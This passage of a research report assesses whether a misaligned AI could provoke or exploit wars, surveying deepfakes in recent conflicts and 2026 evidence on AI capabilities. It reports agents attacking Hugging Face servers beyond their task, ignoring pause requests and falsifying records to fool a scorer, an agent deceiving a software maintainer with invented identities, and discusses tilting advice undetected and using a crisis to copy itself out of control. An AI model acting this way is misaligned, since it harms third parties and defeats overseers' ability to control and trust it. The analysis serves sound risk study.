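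People who urge restraint may be easier to target than people who want to fight, because there are usually fewer of them and their followers wait for their word. Senior Shia clergy helped to hold back reprisals in Iraq for more than two years before the Samarra bombing. A forged sermon calling for revenge, or a forged recording that made such a cleric look like a traitor, might do more harm than many hateful posts, at least until he could publicly deny it. The studies of radio and Facebook measure the effects of hearing more or less incitement, but not the effects of losing a trusted voice for calm.

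## Measuring what fake video, images and audio did in recent wars

Anyone with a few recordings of a general or a cleric can now make a passable copy of his voice. Since 2019 people have used synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) in several wars, and have falsely accused others of using it. Fact-checkers have traced many of the fakes, so we often know what was faked, how many people saw it and how long it lasted. It is usually much less clear whether a government, an army or a market reacted.

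### From Gabon to the Israel–Iran war

The incident that came closest to causing a use of force involved a video that was probably genuine. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was abroad for months. At New Year his government released a short address in which he looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some opponents called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, but loyal forces ended it within hours. Specialists who later examined the video found no good evidence of manipulation. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno write in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) that the deepfake allegation helped to spur the coup. This may overstate the allegation's role, because the soldiers complained that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and a genuine video of a very ill man would do that too.

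On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms on a Ukrainian television channel's website. The head didn't quite fit the body, and Zelensky posted a real video denying it the same day. His government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this. Nobody has reported a unit that surrendered because of the fake. The hackers used a trusted channel, as in Qatar in 2017, but the audience trusted Zelensky more.

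On 22 May 2023 a Twitter account with a paid verification badge and a name resembling Bloomberg's shared a fake picture of black smoke near the Pentagon. US share prices dipped by up to about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department soon said there had been no explosion. This is probably the clearest measured effect of a fake on an institution, partly because markets record prices every second and armies publish no comparable data. The effect was tiny, and traders could reverse it easily, whereas an order to fire is hard to undo.

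During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, somebody altered a video of the Pakistani military's chief spokesman so that he appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It gained nearly 700,000 views on X, and several Indian outlets reported the admission before fact-checkers exposed the fake. Indian television channels also falsely announced that their navy had wrecked Karachi's port, a claim that did not depend on AI. India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including some belonging to news organisations. A public that thinks it is winning can make it harder for leaders to stop fighting, but both governments accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. There is no sign that either chose a target because of a fake.

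Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes an AI-made video of a wrecked airport that was viewed more than 6.8 million times on X. One pro-Iranian account with no obvious ties to Tehran grew from just over 700,000 followers to 1.4 million, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. Most of the fakes showed damage to places that the government concerned could inspect.

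On 23 June, during that war, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, in The New York Times, describe Persian posts in the hours beforehand that urged Iranians to come and free the inmates, and a video of a supposed blast at the entrance that appeared moments after the bombs hit. They attribute both to an Israeli operation. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later judged that AI had probably generated the video. Israel had already decided to bomb the prison, so the video cannot have caused the attack, and no uprising followed.

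### The altered radar picture, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. Early in the war, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed that an Iranian drone had destroyed an American radar in Qatar.

DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes the evidence that the image was forged. The "before" picture showed an American naval base in Bahrain and matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the parked vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and the debris repeated itself. DW gives more than 950,000 views for the newspaper's post, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* mentions millions for all the posts that shared the image. An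 AFP report carried by the Taipei Times (2026) had exposed the forgery by 10 March.

Iran really had hit the base in Bahrain, and The New York Times published genuine satellite pictures of the damage. The fake moved and exaggerated a true event, which made it harder to dismiss. Several satellite companies had also restricted their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, which left the public with little to check the fake against.

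Nobody has reported that any government acted on the picture. American commanders knew the state of their own radar, just as they knew where their carriers were. A forger who wanted a government to escalate would do better to fake something inside its rival's territory, where that government cannot send someone to look. A small state that buys its satellite pictures from companies would be easier to deceive this way than the United States.

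### Counting fakes, views and culprits

Published counts of the 2026 fakes differ greatly because they measure different things. In the New York Times article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, Thompson (2026) counted more than 110 unique AI-made images and videos in about two weeks and said people had seen them millions of times. Copeland, of the fact-checking team BBC Verify, put views of AI videos and fabricated satellite images in the hundreds of millions.

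The most quoted figure, 145 million views, comes from Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026). Cyabra sells detection of fake accounts and AI-made content, so it gains when the problem looks large. The report's summary describes 37,000 pieces of "AI-generated or manipulated narratives", but a later page uses the same number for all content that promoted Iran's version of the war, which could include honest posts by Iran's supporters. The 145 million views are for this wider set. Cyabra attributes about 18 million "potential views" to fake accounts, roughly an eighth of the total even if all of those views were real.

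The figure became more alarming as others repeated it. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes the 145 million as views of "Iranian-linked disinformation content", which fits only part of what Cyabra counted.

Brookings, an American research institute that doesn't sell AI detection, counted the notes mentioning AI that volunteers on X wrote to correct misleading posts, and found more than 5,000 in the first weeks of the war. They made up about 7 to 8 per cent of all notes, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 American election. The search terms included "bot" and "claude", and volunteers can be wrong about what is AI, so the count measures how often people argued about AI and only roughly how much of it there was. It is still good evidence of a large increase.

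Cyabra blames Iran for the fakes mainly because the posts repeated the message and a hashtag of earlier campaigns that it had also linked to Iran. But sincere supporters and people copying popular posts would use the same hashtag. Cyabra has better evidence about some individual accounts. One account, which claimed to be in Los Angeles but which Cyabra places in Iran, had not posted for months before the war. Some of its captions seemed to include the instructions typed into the video generator.

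Iran certainly made some of the fakes. Tuquero (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that it released AI imagery through state-affiliated channels and fake accounts. Iran's opponents also made fakes, which depicted the state losing control, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) by ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh.

Many other producers just wanted money, because X pays users according to how many people see their posts. IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts* quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that people chasing payments were behind 99 per cent of cases. X had been making those payments and has an obvious interest in denying that states run campaigns on its site, so his figure deserves as much suspicion as Cyabra's total. But the Pakistani operator seems a convincing example. X found accounts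 run from Pakistan, some posing as monitors of the war with Iran and others as Israeli women soldiers. X now suspends people from its payments for 90 days if they post AI-made war videos without saying so, though Brookings points out that this relies on labels in the file that anyone can strip out.

People who post fakes for advertising money would be useful to a misaligned AI trying to inflame a war. They spread whatever gets views without asking where it came from, so the AI would need few accounts of its own, and investigators who traced the fakes would mostly find these people.

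### Why views are a poor measure of effect

A view on X may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Some viewers watch a fake for fun, some recognise it, and many already support the side it favours. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the American think tank CSIS, attributes an estimated 224 million views and just over 126,000 engagements, such as likes and replies, to Iranian accounts after the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. That is about one engagement for every 1,800 views. But The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK* gives the 224 million as Cyabra's total for a network that had promoted Scottish independence before the war silenced it. So the total, even if correct, might have nothing to do with the strikes.

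Reach also counts every viewer equally, although very few can order a missile launch. The AWD News story had a tiny audience compared with the fakes that drew tens of millions of views, but Pakistan's defence minister saw it and responded with a nuclear warning. None of those more widely seen fakes is known to have drawn a comparable response.

Reach matters more when a fake is used to incite civilians, because a mob needs many people. But a few hundred views in one mixed town may matter more than a million across the world, and none of the published counts show where the viewers live.

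### Chatbots that vouched for false footage

X users can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under any post and ask whether a picture is real. DFRLab studied more than 100,000 posts in which people did this during the first three days of the June 2025 war. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that when users asked about the AI-made airport video, Grok alternated between confirming and denying that the airport was in ruins, sometimes within the same minute.

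ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes similar failures in the 2026 war. One AI-made video showed missiles falling on Israel in a uniform pattern, with no sound as they landed. Grok called it real and gave a date for the attack in English, but linked it to Gaza in Arabic. Grok also said that genuine footage of a bombed school in the Iranian city of Minab came from Pakistan in 2014. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, found that Grok said the Minab footage was from Kabul in 2021 and later said it was from Iran. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a digital literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question.

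By September, ASL19 had found that Grok also gave correct answers, often when it cited professional fact-checkers. Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's fact-checking project, 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire. ASL19 was counting references to its own work, but other research also suggests that Grok becomes more accurate when it can read fact-checks.

Chatbots could help a provocation succeed because officials and analysts use them too, as in the case of the Chinese ship. ASL19 warns that people already plant web pages to steer chatbots' answers. A forger who did this could make one lie look like two sources, the fake itself and a chatbot's answer confirming it. An analyst in a hurry might mistake that answer for independent confirmation.

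### When people call genuine evidence fake

Two law scholars, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, named the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real story about an embarrassing remark by one of four inactive politicians. Some then saw a statement the researchers had written, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it now is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

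When the story was in writing, the false claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no reply said they would not support him, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw one. When people had watched the remark on video, the claims helped in only one of four comparisons. Calling the story fake did slightly better than an ordinary denial, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to a summary of the study, fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

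It is unclear how well this holds now. The last experiment took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so people may now trust video less. The claim beat video evidence in only one comparison, from that last experiment. By then far fewer participants had never heard of deepfakes, but an election had also just taken place and party loyalty was strong. Participants were also not judging whether a neighbouring country had committed an atrocity.

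People don't always believe the claim that a real recording is AI-made. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, looked at Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. A politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording was AI-made, although investigators found it authentic. Of 105 popular comments on his post, 91 per cent expressed distrust of him. In another case, some commenters believed a fake recording in which the army's commander seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes, and they defended the order. These are small samples of the most-liked comments on X, but they suggest that people judged the recordings mainly by which side they supported.

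The strongest wartime evidence for the liar's dividend comes from Minab, where American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children, while ASL19 counts 160 children and five staff. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Alimardani and Rigot (2026), describes how some opposition accounts abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was real.

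Other people posted fakes about the same deaths. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, found an image falsely said to show wrapped bodies from the strike, and an Iranian embassy posted an AI picture of school backpacks. Even when meant as tributes, such fakes make it easier to deny the deaths.

Alimardani and Rigot also report that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was inventing the civilian deaths until they saw the damage themselves. Others could not tell whether an evacuation warning was genuine, and fake emergency alerts were circulating alongside real ones. Alimardani and Rigot give no figures for how many people stayed put as a result. They trace the distrust to decades of official lying, so AI probably worsened an existing problem.

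Some people now also fake the analysis used to check whether images are real. According to The Cipher Brief, somebody used meaningless heat maps to "prove" that photojournalists' pictures of a strike in Tehran were AI-made. A false analysis of a New York Times photograph, issued in the name of an invented research institute, gained over 600,000 views. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on trials at the International Criminal Court, points out that an accusation of fakery can help a defendant even if it never persuades the judges. In a crisis, an AI that had staged an attack could likewise gain the few days it needed by casting doubt on the footage that exposed it.

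### Whether any decision to use force rested on a fake

As of early October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a government using force because synthetic media deceived it. None of the likeliest counter-examples qualifies. The soldiers in Gabon were rebels reacting to a video that was probably real, and Israel was going to bomb Evin prison anyway. Sudan's war was already about a year old when national television broadcast an AI-made recording of the paramilitary leader plotting with civilian politicians. The Chinese ship case involved no fake footage, and the boarding never happened.

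This is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost none of the 110 fakes Thompson counted were attempts to trick a government into using force. Their makers wanted to cheer up one side, discourage the other or earn money. If all 110 had been separate attempts to trick a government in this way, and all had failed, the success rate of such attempts would probably be below about 3 per cent, because $(1-0.027)^{110} \approx 0.05$. As it is, we can learn little from these failures about a fake designed to get past one particular intelligence service.

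A fake sent privately to a few officials would probably never enter the public record, because fact-checkers find what people post openly. Criminals and others have already impersonated officials in private calls, some of which became known only because a recipient grew suspicious and said so. Officials who acted on a fake would have good reasons to keep quiet, and their government would probably classify the evidence, as the NSA did with evidence about the Gulf of Tonkin.

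We should treat the incidents since 2019 as fairly good evidence that public fakes don't start wars, but as poor evidence about private ones. They still provide some evidence about private fakes, because journalists and historians have looked hard at why the larger wars of these years began and found motives that explain them without any forgery. A hidden fake could more easily cause a raid, an arrest or a drone strike, because few people see the intelligence used and fewer ask about it afterwards.

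## Comparing what provocation requires with what AI systems have shown

Most people who made fakes in recent wars were aiming at the public. A misaligned system that meant to set two governments fighting would need much more than a convincing video. To bring off something like the river story, it would have to:

- produce evidence that survives scrutiny by experts who have reason to doubt it;
- place that evidence in a channel officials trust;
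- predict how particular leaders will react to it;
- keep many agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one) to a single plan;
- get physical acts done, such as the explosion at the pumping station, through people or machines;
- stay unidentified while investigators work.

In 2026, several experiments and two serious incidents showed how far AI systems have come with parts of this list. The systems were trying to pass a test, win an argument or win a game, not to cause a war. The evidence therefore shows what such systems can do, but very little about whether one would want a war, which depends on the calculation about motive.

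### Seven hundred agents against one company

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task, and intended them to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

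Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer in their test worked. The agents took control of some of the company's servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging.

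Nobody had told the agents to organise, but they did it fairly well. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Some abandoned their own task and collected access and passwords that the group might find useful. When one agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

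The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they attacked Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check, so the attack didn't improve any agent's score. Hundreds of agents had misjudged a fairly simple program, even though some had read the paper and code published with the test, and a frightened cabinet would be much harder to predict.

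In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to the models' fixation on "a rather narrow testing goal". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Nine days to find the culprit

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know whose it was. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it ran a Chinese model on its own machines instead.

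OpenAI noticed something odd in its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI could have known much earlier, because agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May and a team inside the company had seen some of this by the end of that month. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

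Nine days would be too long in the river story, where the shelling starts within a week. This was also probably an easy case, because the agents don't seem to have been hiding whose they were and their owner came forward. A company that feared prosecution might have kept quiet, and a system running on stolen computers would have had no owner to come forward.

Using hundreds of agents made the attack easier to reconstruct, though, because they coordinated in writing. Investigators could read the agents' messages to each other and, in many cases, the reasoning behind them. A provocation run by five agents would leave far less evidence, but five agents could also do less.

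The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, because they believed the scorer would read them. METR's investigators found falsified passages, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records they reviewed. Of all these cases, this comes closest to an AI forging evidence for a suspicious expert, although here the expert didn't exist. The investigators could count only the falsifications they noticed, and because the records were so long, they left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

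### The maintainer who refused

Later that month an agent tried to deceive a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had tested seven models on a security puzzle in a simulated network, over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

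In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these acts, and shut everything down within about an hour.

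Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the puzzle had no permitted solution. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

An intelligence analyst is presumably harder to fool than a software maintainer, and has colleagues whose job is to spot deception. Still, AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on somebody being alert. An agent that fails with one software project can try thousands of others, but the river plot has only two intelligence services to deceive, and each failure would put both on guard.

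### Persuading people, and getting them to act

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four former world champions.

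In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with participants who had chatted about something else. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims generally worked about as well as accurate ones. A president who reads a one-page brief would be fairly well protected from this volume of claims, but an analyst who talks to an assistant all day would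 not.

The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again in September, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the fundraising had no detectable effect on new donations. That would reassure a government in a crisis less than a political party, because a provocation only has to work for a week or two. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that an AI may not be able to reach the people it is meant to persuade, and that their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers.

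Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller act than planting a bomb, but people have already recruited saboteurs by text message. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, a young British man, had arranged the job with Russia's Wagner mercenary group over the messaging app Telegram. An AI could send the same sort of messages. Its recruits could also be caught, as Wagner's organiser was within weeks, but they could tell police only about an account on their phones. There is no public record of an AI system commissioning sabotage on its own initiative.

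### Models that play at war

For several years, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which all five models escalated at first and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

To test what moves a model towards war, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how strongly it favoured ordering an invasion, from 0 to 100. In each of five scenarios, he varied seven facts between two values and asked about every combination 100 times, for a total of $5 \times 2^7 \times 100 = 64{,}000$ answers. The average score was 35. Strong support at home added about 26 points and good odds of victory about 23, while each of the drawbacks, such as heavy casualties or international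 condemnation, took off 10 or fewer. A closing window of opportunity made little difference. Larger models mostly responded to the facts in a similar way, but their average scores ranged from 2 to 39.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every game included nuclear threats or alerts, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

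In Payne's games, each model also had to forecast its opponent's next move. In games with no time limit, the best forecaster was off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. In games with a deadline, the forecasts could fail badly. GPT-5.2, which had seemed passive in the open-ended games, turned aggressive when it was about to lose on the last turn, just after its opponents had forecast restraint. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but then predicted another threat. A provoker would be trying to forecast human leaders under this kind of pressure, and Payne's models never had to predict humans.

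The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of escalation answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

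None of this shows that a model would try to start a war. A model that is told to play a leader and picks force from a list is doing what the researchers asked. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of the two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and firing them wins the game at no risk, so firing shows that the model understood the rules. The researchers presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

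The games are also weak evidence of how models compare with human advisers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites an earlier study of a crisis between the United States and China in which models were more aggressive than national security experts, but that is one comparison, and it used older models. The menu in the Jensen study also had no option to ask for more information, which is what an official should do first after receiving an alarming report.

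A calm performance wouldn't prove much either, because a misaligned system that recognised a test would have good reason to look restrained.

### The requirements and the gaps

| Requirement | Best evidence by October 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that survives experts | Agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records METR reviewed | The changes were small, and no AI fake is known to have led a government to use force |
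| A trusted channel | Agents took over servers at Hugging Face and obtained credentials for its messaging | A company's systems are easier to enter than an intelligence service's |
| Predicting leaders | Fairly accurate forecasts of other models in Payne's open-ended games | Bad failures under deadlines, and no test on real leaders |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 attacked together | They obstructed each other and left a long written record |
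| Physical acts | AI raised the average donation by 21 pence in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment | No known case of an AI commissioning sabotage |
| Staying unidentified | Nine days passed before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | The agents had no investigators in mind, and AISI caught its own within three days |

AI systems have come closest to meeting the requirement for coordination, and OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon. AI systems are furthest behind on physical acts and on predicting leaders. Both depend on particular people, and an AI can't practise on a head of government as it can on software.

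A provoker would need nearly all six abilities in one operation, and no system has shown more than two or three together. This keeps $A$, the probability in the chain that a system can stage a convincing provocation, low for two calm, well-defended governments. $A$ could rise quickly, since the agents in both incidents surprised the people testing them.

### An adviser that tilts the judgement

A misaligned system could skip most of the list if one of the governments was already asking it for advice. It could describe a doubtful report as probable, put the hawkish option first, or leave out an intercept that pointed the other way. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but those promises don't cover the advice the humans receive.

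In the bargaining model, an adviser that persuades A's leaders their chance of winning is 0.9 instead of 0.6 does the same damage as forged plans of B's air defences. It could persuade them gradually, through dozens of small estimates that are each defensible.

Such a tilt would be hard to notice in practice. Suppose an honest model recommends a threat of force in 15 per cent of comparable crises, and a tilted one in 25 per cent. A checker would need about 90 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of spotting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly flagging an honest model. No government has that many comparable crises. It can run invented ones repeatedly, as Jensen and colleagues did, but that will catch only a system that can't tell a test from a real crisis. Ordinary models also change their answers from run to run and with the wording of the question, so one odd recommendation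 wouldn't prove that a model was tilted.

Still, ministers also have human advisers whom they have known for years, and the persuasion experiments tested AI against strangers rather than trusted colleagues. A second model from a different developer, given the same raw reports, would expose some of the AI adviser's biases. The plan would also work only if the government had chosen the misaligned system, and biased advice to one government would not affect the other, which would still be offering a settlement. The adviser would be most dangerous to a leader who already leaned towards war and wanted a respectable reason for it.

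### What each variant needs

Exploiting an existing conflict requires almost nothing on the list. The system may have to avoid being identified, but for less time and while investigators are busy elsewhere.

Inflaming a conflict requires more than exploiting one, but much less than provoking one. A rumour meant for an angry town doesn't have to survive expert scrutiny or arrive through an official channel, and people who already want to fight will carry out the physical acts. AI systems can already argue for such a rumour better than most people can, but they lack the standing of human inciters.

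To provoke a war between two governments at peace, an AI system would need nearly every capability relevant to provocation, unless it already advises one of them. It would need less if the two were already close to fighting. After the 2025 attack in Kashmir, for example, a system trying to start a war between India and Pakistan would have had to forge little.

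## Judging the risk that an AI waits for a crisis

A misaligned AI could wait for a crisis it did not cause, then use it to do something people would normally stop, such as copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

An emergency takes up the time of the few people who know an AI system well enough to notice it acting oddly. Managers skip checks, because a week's delay can look reckless in a war. They may also blame a strange event, such as a burst of traffic from a data centre at 3 a.m., on enemy hackers or a tired engineer. And an investigation into how the emergency began won't lead to the AI, which didn't cause it. These advantages would also help human opportunists, so if they are large, there should be records of people waiting for crises they didn't cause.

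### Hungary in 1956 and the Himalayas in 1962

The two usual Cold War examples are weaker than they look. Chinese troops attacked Indian positions in the Himalayas on 20 October 1962, four days after President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and two days before he told the public. But China and India had been quarrelling over the border for years, Chinese leaders appear to have decided in the first half of October to launch a large attack, and snow would soon close the passes. Some historians suspect that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told Beijing what he was doing in Cuba, though the public evidence is thin. China also launched a second offensive in mid-November, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles and when American weapons were already reaching India. It would probably have moved faster if it had been counting on the crisis to distract America.

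Suez affected the Soviet decision on Hungary. On 30 October 1956 the Soviet leaders agreed not to crush the Hungarian revolt by force, but they reversed themselves the next day. Israel had attacked Egypt on the 29th, and Britain and France had sent their ultimatum on the 30th. According to notes of the meeting on the 31st, Khrushchev argued that losing Hungary as well as Egypt would make the Soviet Union look weak. He was also worried about unrest spreading to neighbouring countries, and a crowd in Budapest had just lynched members of the security police. Suez therefore prompted the Soviet leaders to act more because it humiliated them than because it distracted the West. They hardly needed a distraction, since American officials had already signalled that they would not fight for Hungary. Suez did make it harder for Britain and France to condemn the invasion.

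### Hospitals, nights and holidays

Criminals provide better evidence, because they attack often enough for the attacks to be counted. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The U.S. Treasury Department (2023) describes how Trickbot, a Russian gang, launched a wave of ransomware attacks on American hospitals at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. One attack disabled computers and telephones at three Minnesota medical facilities, and ambulances had to go elsewhere. Axios' *U.S., U.K. sanction Russian cybercrime gang Trickbot members* (2023) dates that attack to October 2020. Gang members gloated about how easy the hospitals were to attack and how fast they paid.

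That looks like opportunism, but the Treasury did not claim that the pandemic was the reason. Gangs seem to target hospitals heavily in ordinary years too. Health care was still the sector attackers targeted most in 2025, according to FBI figures reported by the American Hospital Association (2026). Ransomware complaints of all kinds also kept rising after the emergency, from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025 (CU Times, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, 2026).

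In April 2020 the WHO (2020) reported five times as many cyberattacks against it as a year earlier. The total across all targets seems to have changed much less. The HIPAA Journal (2020), citing Microsoft, found that attacks with a COVID theme had risen sharply while the overall number stayed fairly constant, because attackers had reused their existing tools. The pandemic changed the stories they told and some of their victims. A misaligned AI that had been behaving well would have no routine attacks to redirect, so these reports are only weak evidence about whether it would wait for a crisis.

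The claim about holidays comes from the FBI and CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), an advisory that the two agencies issued shortly before Labor Day (CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency). They cited three attacks from that year:

- an energy company stopped operating for a week after an attack just before Mother's Day weekend;
- meat plants in the United States and Australia stopped production after one over Memorial Day weekend;
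- an attack on a software supplier over the Fourth of July weekend affected hundreds of organisations.

The agencies reasoned that attackers get a head start when defenders are at home, but they didn't compare holiday weekends with ordinary weekdays. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints in the first seven months of 2021, about ten a day, so some serious attacks would have fallen on holiday weekends by chance.

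*Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases by the security company Sophos, found that attackers deployed 88 per cent of ransomware outside working hours, which it takes as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. About 70 per cent of the week falls outside those hours, so an attack was roughly three times as likely in any given hour outside them as in one within them. The attacks were spread almost evenly over the days of the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, so these cases support the idea that attackers wait for night, but not that they wait for the weekend. The night attacks might instead reflect the attackers' own working hours, since many ransomware gangs are Russian-speaking and midnight in New York is early morning in Moscow.

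If a gang is already inside a network, waiting until midnight adds only a few hours in which it could be discovered. Waiting for a war could take years, and few criminals would wait that long for an ordinary ransom.

### Do disasters start civil wars?

Rebels might also strike while the government is busy with a disaster. Disasters such as earthquakes are a useful test of this because nobody controls when they happen, but researchers disagree about the results.

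Brancati (2007), in *Political Aftershocks*, studied 185 countries from 1975 to 2002 and found that earthquakes made conflict within a country more likely, especially where they struck densely populated areas of poor countries that already had conflicts. Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, found a higher risk after natural disasters in general. But Slettebak (2012), in *Don't Blame the Weather!*, added storms, floods and other climate-related disasters to a standard model of civil war and found that affected countries had a lower risk of civil war. Bergholt and Lujala (2012) found that such disasters slowed economic growth but did not make civil conflict more likely.

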